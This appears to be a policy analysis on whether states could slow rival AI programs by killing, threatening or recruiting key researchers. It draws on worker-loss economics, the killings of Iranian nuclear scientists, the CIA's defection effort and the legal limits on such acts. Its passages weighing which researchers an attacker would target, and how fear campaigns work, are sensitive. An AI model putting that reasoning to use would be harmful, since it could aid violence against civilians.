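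If the skill lies in the partnership, it matters whether a team breaks up or leaves together. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. This suggests that poaching a whole team moves the partnership from one program to another, while killing or arresting some members destroys it.

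None of this shows what the employer loses. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) provides the nearest evidence, covering about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in German firms with fewer than 30 employees. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the following year, mostly among people in the same occupation as the dead worker, and the remaining workers became more likely to stay. The higher earnings suggest that the firms could not easily hire equally good replacements, since they would otherwise have had no reason to pay their remaining staff more.

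From these changes Jäger and colleagues infer that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary. Surveys of firms' spending on recruitment and training usually find a cost of about a month's pay. The cost is higher where few people outside the firm have the necessary skill, and each further replacement costs more when a firm has to hire several people at once. The figures depend on an economic model, and the study has no data on the firms' revenue or productivity. Most of the workers had ordinary jobs, with average pay of about €27,000. A leading AI company could easily afford to spend three years' salary on replacing a researcher, so its problem would be how long the replacement takes.

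### What carries over to AI companies

The damage to German physics departments lasted because they made weaker appointments for decades. An AI company that loses one researcher can still offer the same pay and compute, keeps most of its reputation, and can make someone else an offer the next day. It should recover far better than the German departments did, unless others wanted to work there because of that researcher. A campaign that made good candidates afraid to join would be a more serious threat, because the company would then struggle to hire well, as the German departments did.

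The damage may also come too late to be useful. Among the life scientists it took three or four years to show up, which is of little use to a state that wants to delay its rival by months. But part of that lag came from grants and publishing, which hardly matter to a company. Jaravel and colleagues found that inventors' output declined gradually mainly in technologies where one patent takes a long time to lead to the next. AI researchers can often run a small experiment in days, so both the damage and the recovery would probably show much sooner.

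I don't think the fourfold difference between scientists and equipment in Waldinger's figures applies to compute, because a mathematics department in the 1930s needed little more than an office and a library.

The labour and compute formula, with *a* at 0.4, gives the opposite ranking. The recovery of the bombed departments also doesn't show that equipment is quick to replace. Waldinger has data for only seven dates, so he can say that the departments had caught up by 1961, but recovery could have taken up to 16 years after the war. The benefit of rebuilding may carry over, since a company that loses old chips will probably buy better ones.

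The need for compute also makes it harder for outsiders to fill a gap. A biologist from another field could start work on a dead star scientist's subject with a modest laboratory, but a newcomer to frontier AI needs a company's permission to use its chips. Still, the company can give the lost researcher's share of compute to someone with a different idea, which might help if the star had been defending a poor approach. A rival state may also have several AI companies, each with its own chips, so the loss of a researcher could slow one company without slowing the country much.

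Large teams also offer some protection, because most colleagues of a dead inventor or a dismissed professor carried on as before. The people whose work is at risk are the few who worked directly with the person who died or left. In a large AI team, that could be a handful or several dozen, depending on how the company divides the work.

Finally, an attacker would not choose victims at random, so the average effect of a chance death could badly understate what a well-informed attacker might achieve. German departments lost much more when they lost a star, and Jaravel and colleagues found a much larger effect when the dead inventor was among the most cited 2 percent. But an outsider mostly has to go by public reputation, and *Superstar Extinction* gives some idea of the effect of choosing that way. Each of its 112 scientists stood out by at least one public measure, such as grants, citations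 or prizes, and their coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent on average.

An attacker could also remove several members of a team at once, including the people who would have stood in for each other. Single deaths provide little evidence about the effect of such a loss. The German dismissals are a better guide, since some departments lost more than half their scientists within a few years, but those departments were not racing to finish a particular project. A killing might also frighten the victim's colleagues into leaving or lead a government to guard them, whereas a heart attack would not. The scientists killed in Iran's nuclear program are the closer comparison for those reactions.

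## Killed scientists: Iran's nuclear program

Iran's nuclear program is the best-documented case of a state trying to slow a rival by killing its scientists. About 20 people with links to Iranian nuclear weapons work died in attacks between 2010 and 2026, eleven of them within days of each other. The attackers chose them for their skills, and their colleagues knew they could be next. Studies of sudden deaths can't cover either factor. However, the largest wave of killings coincided with a bombing campaign, which makes the effect of those killings very hard to measure.

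### The killings before 2025

Political scientists Jordan and Whitlark, whose count Frazier used, conclude in Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* that targeting scientists may not be effective at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

In the early 1960s Israel also threatened and attacked German engineers who were developing rockets for Egypt. Most of the Germans left within a few years, and the project never gave Egypt a useful missile. It's hard to tell how much the violence contributed, because West Germany had also offered the engineers jobs at home and the rockets had serious guidance problems.

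Iran's secret effort to build a bomb, the Amad Plan, ran until 2003. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, think Iran stopped developing a warhead then, but Israel and some experts think it secretly kept key parts of the effort going. Officials from Amad moved to what is now SPND, a research organisation under Iran's defence ministry.

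Attackers killed two leading Amad Plan scientists, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, in 2010. A third, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, narrowly survived an attempt the same year. By early 2012, confirmed or possible attacks had killed or injured five scientists and engineers, according to Tobey's *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* (2012). Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan, was assassinated in November 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six deaths before 2025 and attributes the campaign to Israel.

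These early killings don't seem to have achieved much. Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, thought the benefits were "modest at best" and that killings might delay a weapons program but wouldn't halt it. The Institute, a Washington think tank, argues strongly that the later killings mattered, but it accepts that Iran could, in the long run, manage the losses it suffered before 2025. Abbasi-Davani became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation the year after the attempt on his life.

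### June 2025 and the war of 2026

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day war against Iran, which the United States joined by striking three nuclear sites. Israel said it killed eleven senior nuclear scientists on June 13 and in the following days, The Washington Post reported. Agahi puts reported deaths at 14 or more, and the Institute identified 19. Many of the scientists' relatives also died.

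The Institute found no evidence that any of the eight people missing from Israel's list had worked for Amad or SPND, so the disagreement about the total matters less than it seems to. However, little information about the eight is public. One was an antenna specialist, and another was the wife of a scientist on the list.

Israel seems to have thought that very few people had the most important experience. Its intelligence services listed about 100 key figures and narrowed the list to about a dozen, according to The Yeshiva World's *How Israel and the U.S. Chose War Over Diplomacy*. Israeli officials had concluded by early 2025 that attacking infrastructure alone would not set the program back far enough.

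Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Israel's military, the IDF (2026), announced that it had killed the chairman of SPND, Hossein Jabal Amelian, and a former chairman, Reza Mozaffari-Nia, in the opening attack. SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, died a month later with members of his family, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). Iranian media called Fouladvand "an ordinary citizen", so public counts of scientists killed in 2026 may well be too low. A truce paused the fighting in April, and in June the United States and Iran announced a deal to halt the war.

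### Why the killings of 2025 may have mattered

The eleven scientists on Israel's list were 60 years old on average. According to the Institute, at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, and six had been senior managers at SPND. Amad is Iran's only known full attempt to build a bomb. A young Iranian physicist can learn the theory at a university, but nobody can gain experience running such a project until Iran starts another one.

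The eleven also had overlapping skills. Six knew about explosives, four about measuring how components behaved in tests, and at least three about simulations relevant to nuclear weapons. When Shahriari died in 2010, at least three colleagues who had published with him on related calculations remained: Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi. All three were on Israel's list in 2025. As in Kremer's O-ring model, the damage depends on whether anyone is left who can do the job, and nobody outside Iran knows whether these three were the last who could.

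Secrecy may have made the losses worse. The Institute reasons that a program so afraid of leaks probably let only a few people know about its latest work and how the parts fit together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive in Tehran and damaged sites that probably held equipment and data. If the Institute is right, a successor would have had fewer people to ask and fewer records to learn from. But the Institute is inferring this from how secret programs usually work, and Iran may have kept other copies.

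During the war, Israel also used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards and safety to informants. Engineers who joined a secret project would therefore have to worry about informants among their colleagues as well as about Israel. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS shortly after the war, predicted that fear would keep some experts from working openly and that distrust would make recruitment harder. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that the dead scientists' successors might be less willing to work on a weapons program.

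All of this is plausible, but there is very little evidence about how scientists reacted. In the two best-known cases, they kept working after they were attacked. Fouladvand had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife, and he was SPND's head of research when he died nine months later. Abbasi-Davani stayed in the nuclear program after 2010 and later said on Iranian television that he would work on a bomb if asked. But both men were senior and committed. A 30-year-old engineer with a choice of employers might well have reacted differently, and nobody would have reported it.

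### What Iran still had

The scientists' age is also a reason to think they could be replaced. People of 60 have had decades to train their successors, and some of the eleven would have retired soon anyway. Ten of them held university positions. Abbasi-Davani and Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, another leading figure in Amad, each supervised many master's and doctoral theses. According to the Institute, the former Amad scientists taught relevant subjects at universities partly to create a pool of recruits for the secret program.

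Iran had also prepared for losing people and facilities. When its leaders scaled down the Amad Plan in 2003, Tehranchi told a planning meeting that the project should document everything it had done. Alimohammadi wanted to preserve the records and keep good staff in scientific work. Israel stole much of the archive in 2018, but Iran could still use any copies it had kept. Such records can help a successor avoid many of the mistakes made the first time, though MacKenzie and Spinardi would argue that documents can't replace a designer's judgment.

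Iranian officials disagreed about how bad the losses were. One said hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the eleven were professors, said the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill. The university president is more believable, since admitting to a gap did not help Iran's image. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) recounts how Iran quickly replaced the political and military leaders it lost in the 2026 war, but appointing a new commander takes much less time than training a new weapons designer.

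Israel's own statements are some of the best evidence that work continued. On June 30, 2025, the Israeli military spokesman Effie Defrin said of the dead scientists, "They don't have any substitutes", according to JNS's *Israel Believes Iranian Nuclear Program Was Set Back By Years*. He expected Iran to need years to rebuild that expertise. But on March 3, 2026, the Israeli military announced a strike on a site near Tehran where it said nuclear scientists were developing key weapons components. The Jerusalem Post reports that the site may have played a key role in Iran's attempts to recover after June 2025.

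If the second statement is true, Iran had scientists working on weapons again within nine months, despite the killings and threats, though they may have been much less capable than the people they replaced. The second statement could also be wrong. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) notes that the IAEA has seen no evidence of a structured weapons program.

### The law of December 2020

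Killing a scientist can also make the target state expand its program. After Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent, use more advanced centrifuges (the machines that enrich it) and reduce some IAEA monitoring unless Iran got sanctions relief. Agahi treats this as the clearest sign that killing individuals doesn't stop a nuclear program.

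The consequences were large. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that a bomb needs, to about 90 percent in weapons-grade uranium. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA also lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iran could have made more centrifuges between then and June 2025 than the IAEA saw installed at Iran's two main enrichment plants. Any state that wanted to attack those centrifuges or negotiate their removal would first have to find out whether they existed.

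Before the assassination, the United States had left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran was already enriching uranium beyond the deal's limits, so the killing does not explain everything that followed. It probably made the law easier to pass. It also removed expertise in weapons design, while the law increased the supply of enriched uranium, so Iran could fall behind in designing a bomb while making progress on the material for one.

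Tobey warned in 2012 that assassinations could provoke retaliation, hurt diplomacy and make a covert program harder to monitor. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, added that the world needs the cooperation of such experts to deal with nuclear dangers. The monitoring problem is the most awkward for the attacking state, because without inspections it can't easily check whether the killings slowed the program.

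### How long was the delay?

Estimates after June 2025 of how far Iran's nuclear program had been set back ranged from several months to many years. They differ partly because some are for rebuilding the whole program and others are for making one bomb from whatever survived. CSIS points out that rebuilding takes much longer.

The American intelligence estimates are the most useful for measuring delay, because the same agencies estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb both before and after the strikes. According to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, the estimate was three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards. Everything that Israel and the United States did in the 12-day war, including the killings, therefore caused a delay of about six months.

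The Institute disputes this figure. In May 2026 it judged that Iran had little chance of completing a working weapon even in one to two years, according to Vilches Arguello in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. The table compares the main estimates.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US intelligence agencies | Before June 2025 | Three to six months to a bomb | Miami Herald |
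| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | Program set back by several months | CSIS |
| Israeli military | June 2025 | More than two years to rebuild | JNS |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Mid-2025 | Ability to develop weapons set back "many years" | CSIS |
| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, arms control experts | Mid-2025 | A bomb possible within a year | CSIS |
| US intelligence agencies | Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | Nine months to a year to a bomb | Miami Herald |
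| Institute for Science and International Security | May 2026 | Low chance of a working bomb even in one to two years | Vilches Arguello |

Israel's military had just fought the war and had an obvious interest in calling it a success. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure came from a leaked early report, which CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes as a low-confidence judgment based on limited information.

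The American agencies and the Institute may disagree less than they seem to, because how soon Iran could assemble a bomb is a separate question from how likely the bomb would be to work. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who runs the Institute, told Iran International in June 2026 that Iran would need at least a year to try to build one, with much less certainty of success than before. If killing experienced designers mostly makes failure more likely, an estimate of the delay in months will miss much of the effect. A government might hesitate to rush to build a bomb that might not work, particularly when a failed attempt would invite another attack.

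### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the killings

A bomb requires weapons-grade uranium and a device that can set it off. Killing designers slows work on the device, while bombing enrichment plants slows the production of uranium. A country can work on both at once, so the slower of the two determines when the bomb is ready.

It makes little sense to ask what share of the real delay came from the killings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Iran initially needs one month to enrich the uranium and five months to build the device. If it does both at the same time, it gets a bomb in five months. Bombing then raises the time for the uranium to nine months, and the killings raise the time for the device to eight. Iran now gets a bomb in nine months, a delay of four. The bombing alone would have caused the same delay, but the killings alone would still have caused a delay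 of three months. They would also start to matter again if Iran turned out to have a hidden enrichment plant.

The 2026 war comes a bit closer to separating the two. According to The Jerusalem Post, the new strikes mostly hit weapons development sites and did little further damage to enrichment plants. Israel also killed the head of SPND and its research chief, but the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb did not change.

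The estimate may not have changed because uranium was still the slower part, so further damage to weapons development made no difference to the total time. The agencies may also have thought these losses were small, or their estimate may be too coarse to reflect them. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, was not surprised by the unchanged estimate, because recent American strikes had not concentrated on nuclear targets and, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had its uranium.

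Even the work on the device suffered several kinds of damage at once. Lamson told Fox News that strikes had hit at least 11 sites related to weapons development since 2024. The work needs both experts and laboratories, and losing either would stall it, so the effect of the killings is hard to isolate. Sabotage causes the same problem for the earlier period. In 2010, when Alimohammadi and Shahriari died, Iran was also dealing with Stuxnet, malicious software that had wrecked centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant.

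Political decisions may matter more than any of this. If Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, the killings had no active project to delay, and every estimate describes how long Iran would take if it decided to build a bomb. Attacks can make that decision more or less likely. CSIS notes that Iraq tried to continue in secret after Israel bombed its reactor, whereas Syria did not rebuild after losing its own in 2007. The June 2025 attacks on Iran also wrecked the prospects at the time for an agreement to limit its program, according to The Washington Post. A fair comparison would include the delay such an agreement might have achieved.

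### Where the program stood in late 2026

By November 2026, the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating in June 2025 were still out of action or badly damaged. Iran had not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Albright had said in June that Iran was not enriching any uranium and had lost most of its roughly 22,000 centrifuges.

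Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, but the war began that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The program was far smaller than before the two wars, but it had not disappeared. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran expert at the European Council on Foreign Relations, thought the capability was largely still there, as quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The state of Iran's weapons expertise is even less certain than that of its uranium, because an inspector with access can weigh uranium but would struggle to find out whether a new designer is as good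 as the old one.

### AI researchers among the dead

Iranian media described two people who died in June 2025 as AI specialists. One was Majid Tajan Jari, a young researcher and university teacher who died of injuries from an explosion in a building across from his home. The Institute could not establish whether he was a target or had any role in nuclear weapons work.

The other case is even less clear. An Iranian government letter lists Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, aged 33, as a leading AI specialist. Media reports named Mahdi Zakerian Amiri as a scientist killed in the war, but the Institute identified a man of that name as a specialist in international relations and could not resolve the discrepancy.

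Iranian state media outlet Press TV goes further. Its article *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) suggests that Israel was behind the death of Ali Ehsanian, an AI researcher. No independent source has confirmed this. Press TV also listed AI among the fields of the scientists and academics Iran lost in the two wars. The Iranian government has an interest in describing the killings as an attack on Iranian science in general. None of these reports shows that Israel killed anyone because of work on AI.

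### How a frontier AI program differs

The first difference is size. Israel thought that about a dozen people were critical to Iran's weapons work. A frontier AI program has far more people doing closely related work. DeepSeek had about 200 researchers, and the largest American AI companies employ thousands of people. Some specialties within a company may still depend on a handful of staff, but a company that lost eleven people would probably still have many others who understood most of what they did.

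AI companies are also more open than Iran's weapons program. An Iranian weapons scientist could not publish the secret work or take it to another employer. AI researchers often can, which makes it harder to destroy knowledge by removing them. The difference could shrink if companies split their staff into isolated groups to guard against spies, because fewer people would then know each secret, as in Iran.

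Age may be the most important difference between the Iranian scientists and AI researchers. The Iranian scientists had gained their rarest experience more than 20 years earlier, in a project that Iran could not easily repeat. Frontier AI researchers are mostly in their twenties and thirties, and their methods are often only a few years old. A replacement has much less to catch up on and can gain experience from the next training run, if the company still has the compute.

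However, fear could do more damage to an AI company than to SPND. The company's researchers are mostly civilians who did not choose a dangerous job, and many could find well-paid work elsewhere within weeks. A government that could replace eleven dead researchers fairly quickly might still struggle to keep several hundred who were afraid.

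## Defectors: the effort to recruit Iran's nuclear scientists

In 2005, before most of the killings, the CIA began an effort called Brain Drain to slow Iran's nuclear program by persuading its scientists to leave. It is the best-known case of a state using defection mainly to deprive a rival of skilled people. Several people who worked on it or knew about it have said it slowed Iran, but none has said by how much.

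### Whom the CIA wanted and what it offered

Intelligence agencies usually want defectors for what they know. With Brain Drain, the CIA also wanted to weaken Iran's nuclear program, according to *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect*, the Los Angeles Times article that revealed the effort in December 2007. The newspaper reported that the CIA's earlier defection efforts had not generally had this aim, and inferred that American officials thought Iran still had few enough experts for the losses to set the program back.

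The CIA listed dozens of people it hoped to recruit. A former official said it chose them only by how much Iran's progress would slow if they left.

The White House and the CIA disagreed about how widely to make the offer. Officials at the National Security Council wanted to spread the word among Iranians that the United States would help people leave. The CIA wanted to approach only a few people, because a wide offer would alert Iran's intelligence service. Even with a short list, the agency assumed that Iran was watching its leading scientists and that some apparent defectors could be decoys.

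A wide offer attracts people who are unhappy or badly paid, and losing them may barely affect the program. A short list targets the people Iran would miss most, but Iran has every reason to treat them well and guard them closely. The CIA's preferred approach seems to have mostly prevailed, but the people who left were still not the ones the agency wanted most.

Defectors could get a new home abroad and financial support for life. In *Spy Schools*, the journalist Daniel Golden cites a former intelligence officer who said that the CIA also tried hard to bring out a scientist's wife and children and paid for the children's education up to graduate school. One centrifuge engineer agreed to defect only if he could study for a doctorate at MIT. The university at first refused to consider him because the CIA had got him out of Iran without his diplomas. The CIA could also spend between $500,000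 and $2 million just to create a chance to speak to a scientist.

### Did it slow Iran down?

The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times and the former officer who spoke to Golden were anonymous, but Kevin Chalker, another former CIA officer, spoke openly to The New Yorker in 2026 about recruiting Iranian scientists. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran* describes what he said and why.

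| Source | Reported result | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times | Fewer than six well-placed people left, none of them essential, but "we did slow the program" | Anonymous, and speaking about their own side's operation |
| Former officer quoted by Golden | Enough scientists defected to hinder the program | Anonymous, with no number of defectors |
| Chalker, as reported by SpyTalk | Three quarters of the scientists he approached agreed to cooperate | Wants to repair his reputation and probably to find new clients |

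The 2007 account is the most believable because the officials admitted things that made the recruitment effort look weak. The defectors came from the middle and upper ranks, and none could describe Iran's nuclear work as a whole. The former official who said that Iran's program had slowed also assumed that Iran had replacements for the defectors. Both statements can be true, because even a good replacement needs time to learn the job. Five departures might have delayed particular tasks by a few weeks or months.

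Chalker's account needs more care, because he sells intelligence services and benefits from a reputation for recruiting nuclear scientists. According to SpyTalk, David Kirkpatrick, who wrote the New Yorker article, persuasively confirmed the main points with other sources but also caught Chalker exaggerating. Chalker had also faced a lawsuit, since settled, and years of bad publicity about his later work for Qatar. An Associated Press investigation, *World Cup host Qatar used ex-CIA officer to spy on FIFA* (2021), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that he had helped Qatar spy on football officials. Chalker denied any illegal surveillance and said that some of the documents were forgeries.

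His figure also measures cooperation rather than defection. A scientist who agrees to pass on secrets and goes back to work has cooperated but is still part of Iran's program. Chalker could therefore have persuaded three quarters of the people he approached to cooperate while only a handful left the country.

Chalker told Kirkpatrick that his work had "prevented Iran from getting a nuke". This is hard to believe, since American intelligence agencies think Iran had stopped its weapons work two years before Brain Drain began. Iran was then rapidly expanding its ability to enrich uranium. The IAEA counted almost 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz in November 2007, up from a few hundred a year earlier. Iran might have moved even faster without the defections, but any delay was too small for outsiders to see.

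### When refusing could mean death

SpyTalk quotes Kirkpatrick's view that Chalker succeeded mainly because he gave scientists the choice to "defect or die". The scientists knew Israel was killing people like them. One of Chalker's colleagues thought the approach was almost humanitarian, because it offered them a way to survive.

That description may be unfair, because the CIA may have contributed to the danger. Golden's source said that the agency consulted Israel on whom to approach, and SpyTalk writes that the CIA passed names to the Israelis. If so, the US government was offering scientists safety while helping the government that threatened to kill them. A scientist who believed the threat had no free choice, even if it was a bluff. One who refused also had to decide whether to tell Iranian security about the approach, since reporting it would invite suspicion and hiding it could look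 like treason.

It is far from clear that refusal meant death. Chalker is confident that the scientists who turned him down died "one way or another", but he could not name any whom Americans had killed. Six scientists are known to have died in attacks before 2025. Even if all six had refused Chalker, and they made up the quarter who said no, he would have approached only 24 people. He was also already working for Qatar in 2010, when the best-known killings began. Unless many killings never became public, he either approached few scientists or was wrong about what happened to those who refused.

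The threat also makes his success rate hard to learn from. A state that offered the same money and safety without any killings should expect fewer people to accept. Fewer than six people had left by 2007, before the best-known killings, so that figure is probably a better guide to what rewards alone can achieve.

### What happened to Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri was a university researcher who worked for Iran's atomic energy agency. In 2009 he went to Saudi Arabia as a pilgrim and vanished, and he later turned up in America. *More Amiri* (Youssef, 2010) quotes a news report in which American officials said he had already been informing the CIA from inside Iran for several years. The Washington Post, as summarised by Asharq Al-Awsat, reported that the CIA paid him $5 million from a secret program to encourage defections.

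Amiri then changed his mind. In one video he said that the CIA had kidnapped and tortured him, and in another he said that he had come to the United States to study. American officials insisted that he had always been free to leave. Sadjadpour (2010), in *Curious Case of Missing Iranian Scientist*, thought Amiri went home mainly because his wife and child were still in Iran and the government was putting extreme pressure on them. Amiri denied that his family had any problems, but he could hardly have said otherwise in his position.

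Amiri returned to Tehran in July 2010 to a hero's welcome, but American sanctions stopped him from moving the money to Iran. Just after his return, an American official told the Associated Press that Amiri had supplied "significant, original information", the Press Herald reported. Within months he was in jail. Iran hanged him for spying in August 2016, and his mother said that he had not had a fair trial, according to Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist (UPDATE)* (2016).

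Amiri's departure probably did not slow Iran's nuclear program. Sadjadpour did not think Amiri was a major figure, and believed that Iran divided its nuclear work so strictly that someone like him could reveal little. Officials quoted in Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016) disagreed about how valuable his information was. Iran's judiciary called it vital, which helped to justify the execution, while an American official in 2010 had called it merely useful.

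Recruits who stay in Iran run serious risks too. A Reuters investigation, published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA*, describes an informant named Hosseini who spent nearly a decade in prison after CIA negligence made him easy to identify. Recruits who settle safely in the United States often struggle as well. Former CIA officer Bob Baer told NBC Bay Area that defectors "just don't integrate well" and that few of them succeed in their new lives.

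### Defection compared with killing

Killing can remove people who would never agree to leave. Brain Drain recruited nobody essential in its first two years, while the people killed in June 2025 included former senior managers of Iran's weapons work. However much it pays defectors, a state whose only aim is to remove the most important scientists will therefore find defection a poor substitute for killing.

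Defection is much better for gathering information, but an informant who stays at work can be even more useful. After Amiri left Iran, he could describe what he already knew but could no longer report new developments. The CIA's aims of slowing the program and gathering information therefore conflicted, because each scientist it took out of Iran could no longer observe the program from inside.

Defection is also easier to reverse than assassination. A defector can go home and tell investigators what the CIA asked about and what it already seemed to know. But mistakenly recruiting someone unimportant does less harm than killing them, since it only wastes some money. Killing can also remove a possible recruit. Masoud Alimohammadi, who died in a bombing in 2010, was thought to have ties to the Iranian opposition, and intelligence officers had raided his home the day before, according to WEKU's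 *Covert War With Iran* (2011).

The effects on colleagues are harder to compare. After a defection, they have less to fear from the foreign state than after a killing, but they are more likely to come under suspicion at home, since investigators will want to know who helped and who might go next. Managers may then ban travel and tell each person less, which would slow the work. Nobody has measured how much this happened in Iran. Defection seems less likely to provoke a political reaction. Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and no known defection led to anything similar.

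### The American reward of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, the US State Department offered up to $20 million, and possibly relocation abroad, for information about Iran's nuclear program. The offer covers facilities, equipment and personnel, including scientists and their movements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Offers $20 Million Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026) reports that the department did not say what information would earn the full $20 million. The department's rewards program has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people since 1984, an average of around $2 million each.

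This is close to the broad offer that the National Security Council wanted in 2005, except that the government now makes it publicly and rewards people for information rather than for leaving. An engineer could claim the reward by reporting on a colleague and then go back to work. Information about where scientists are could help someone kill them, so the offer has some of the same ambiguity as Chalker's.

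The timing of the offer suggests that the United States still lacked important information after eight months of war. KZTV's *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program* (2026) notes that President Trump had repeatedly claimed that Iran's nuclear capabilities were obliterated.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay at home

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists could barely live on their pay. Western governments worried that countries such as Iran and North Korea would hire them, so they paid the scientists to stay where they were and do civilian research. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began work in 1994 and went on to support tens of thousands of scientists. Russia later withdrew, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

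Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to find out whether Western grants made them less willing to work in such states. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say this. The grants may not explain the whole difference, because a scientist who can win one probably has better options at home. Saying they would consider such a job also doesn't mean they would take it.

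*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) provides better evidence that small grants can change careers. A program funded by the investor George Soros gave money to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, and Ganguli compared scientists who barely qualified with those who narrowly missed out. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold and made them more likely to stay in science. Most were not weapons scientists, however, so the study can't show whether the money kept anyone from working on a foreign bomb.

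Such programs can also fund people they were not meant to reach. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal programs, examined a similar Department of Energy effort. More than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit younger scientists. This is a serious drawback for a state that wants to slow a rival, because the grants may keep the rival's laboratories going.

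### Which inducements might work on AI researchers

Most AI researchers don't need to defect, because they can resign and openly join a competitor. A state that wants them usually needs little more than a visa and an employer willing to pay. The $5 million the CIA offered Amiri would not impress the most famous researchers, since Meta reportedly offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses 20 times as large. Researchers who are already rich may care more about good access to compute and the freedom to publish than about money.

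Helping families is probably the part of the Iran effort that would transfer best to AI researchers. A researcher who can legally leave may still refuse if a partner can't work in the new country or elderly parents have to stay behind. Visas for relatives cost a government very little compared with what companies pay for talent. Such visas might have kept Amiri in the United States if Iran had let his family leave.

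A state that recruits AI researchers also stands to gain more than the CIA did. The United States wanted information from Iranian engineers but had little use for their labour, whereas an AI researcher who changes countries can start work on the new employer's next model.

Grants like those in Russia look less promising. They worked, as far as they did, because scientists' pay had collapsed and the Russian government had agreed to them. Neither is true of today's leading AI programs. A fund with plenty of compute might still attract researchers who want to leave frontier work for medicine or AI safety. This would remove them from their old program without sending them to a rival. The fund would have to avoid subsidising the laboratories it was trying to draw researchers away from.

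Secret defection would matter more if a state stopped its AI researchers from travelling or moved them into a secret project. Recruits would then have to worry about relatives left behind, as Amiri did, and the most valuable people would again be the best guarded. Threats might push some researchers to leave, but skilled ones would have offers from several countries and little reason to choose the one that had threatened them.

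## Law and ethics of killing or coercing researchers

A state that kills another country's researchers in peacetime almost always breaks international law, whatever they work on. In war, it may attack scientists who belong to the enemy's armed forces, but lawyers disagree about whether it may attack civilians who design weapons. Almost any reading of the rules protects civilians who train general-purpose AI models for a company.

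### Before a war starts

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, and human rights law forbids them from killing people arbitrarily. Outside an armed conflict, a state's agents may kill someone only to stop an immediate threat to life, and a scientist driving to work poses no such threat.

Self-defense is the main exception. The Charter lets a state use force if an armed attack occurs, and many governments think it may also act against an imminent one. *Science Under the Gun* (Garren, 2016) quotes a traditional definition of an imminent threat as one that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Garren concludes that the killings of Iranian scientists up to 2012 were unjustified, because Iran was still several years from being able to build a bomb.

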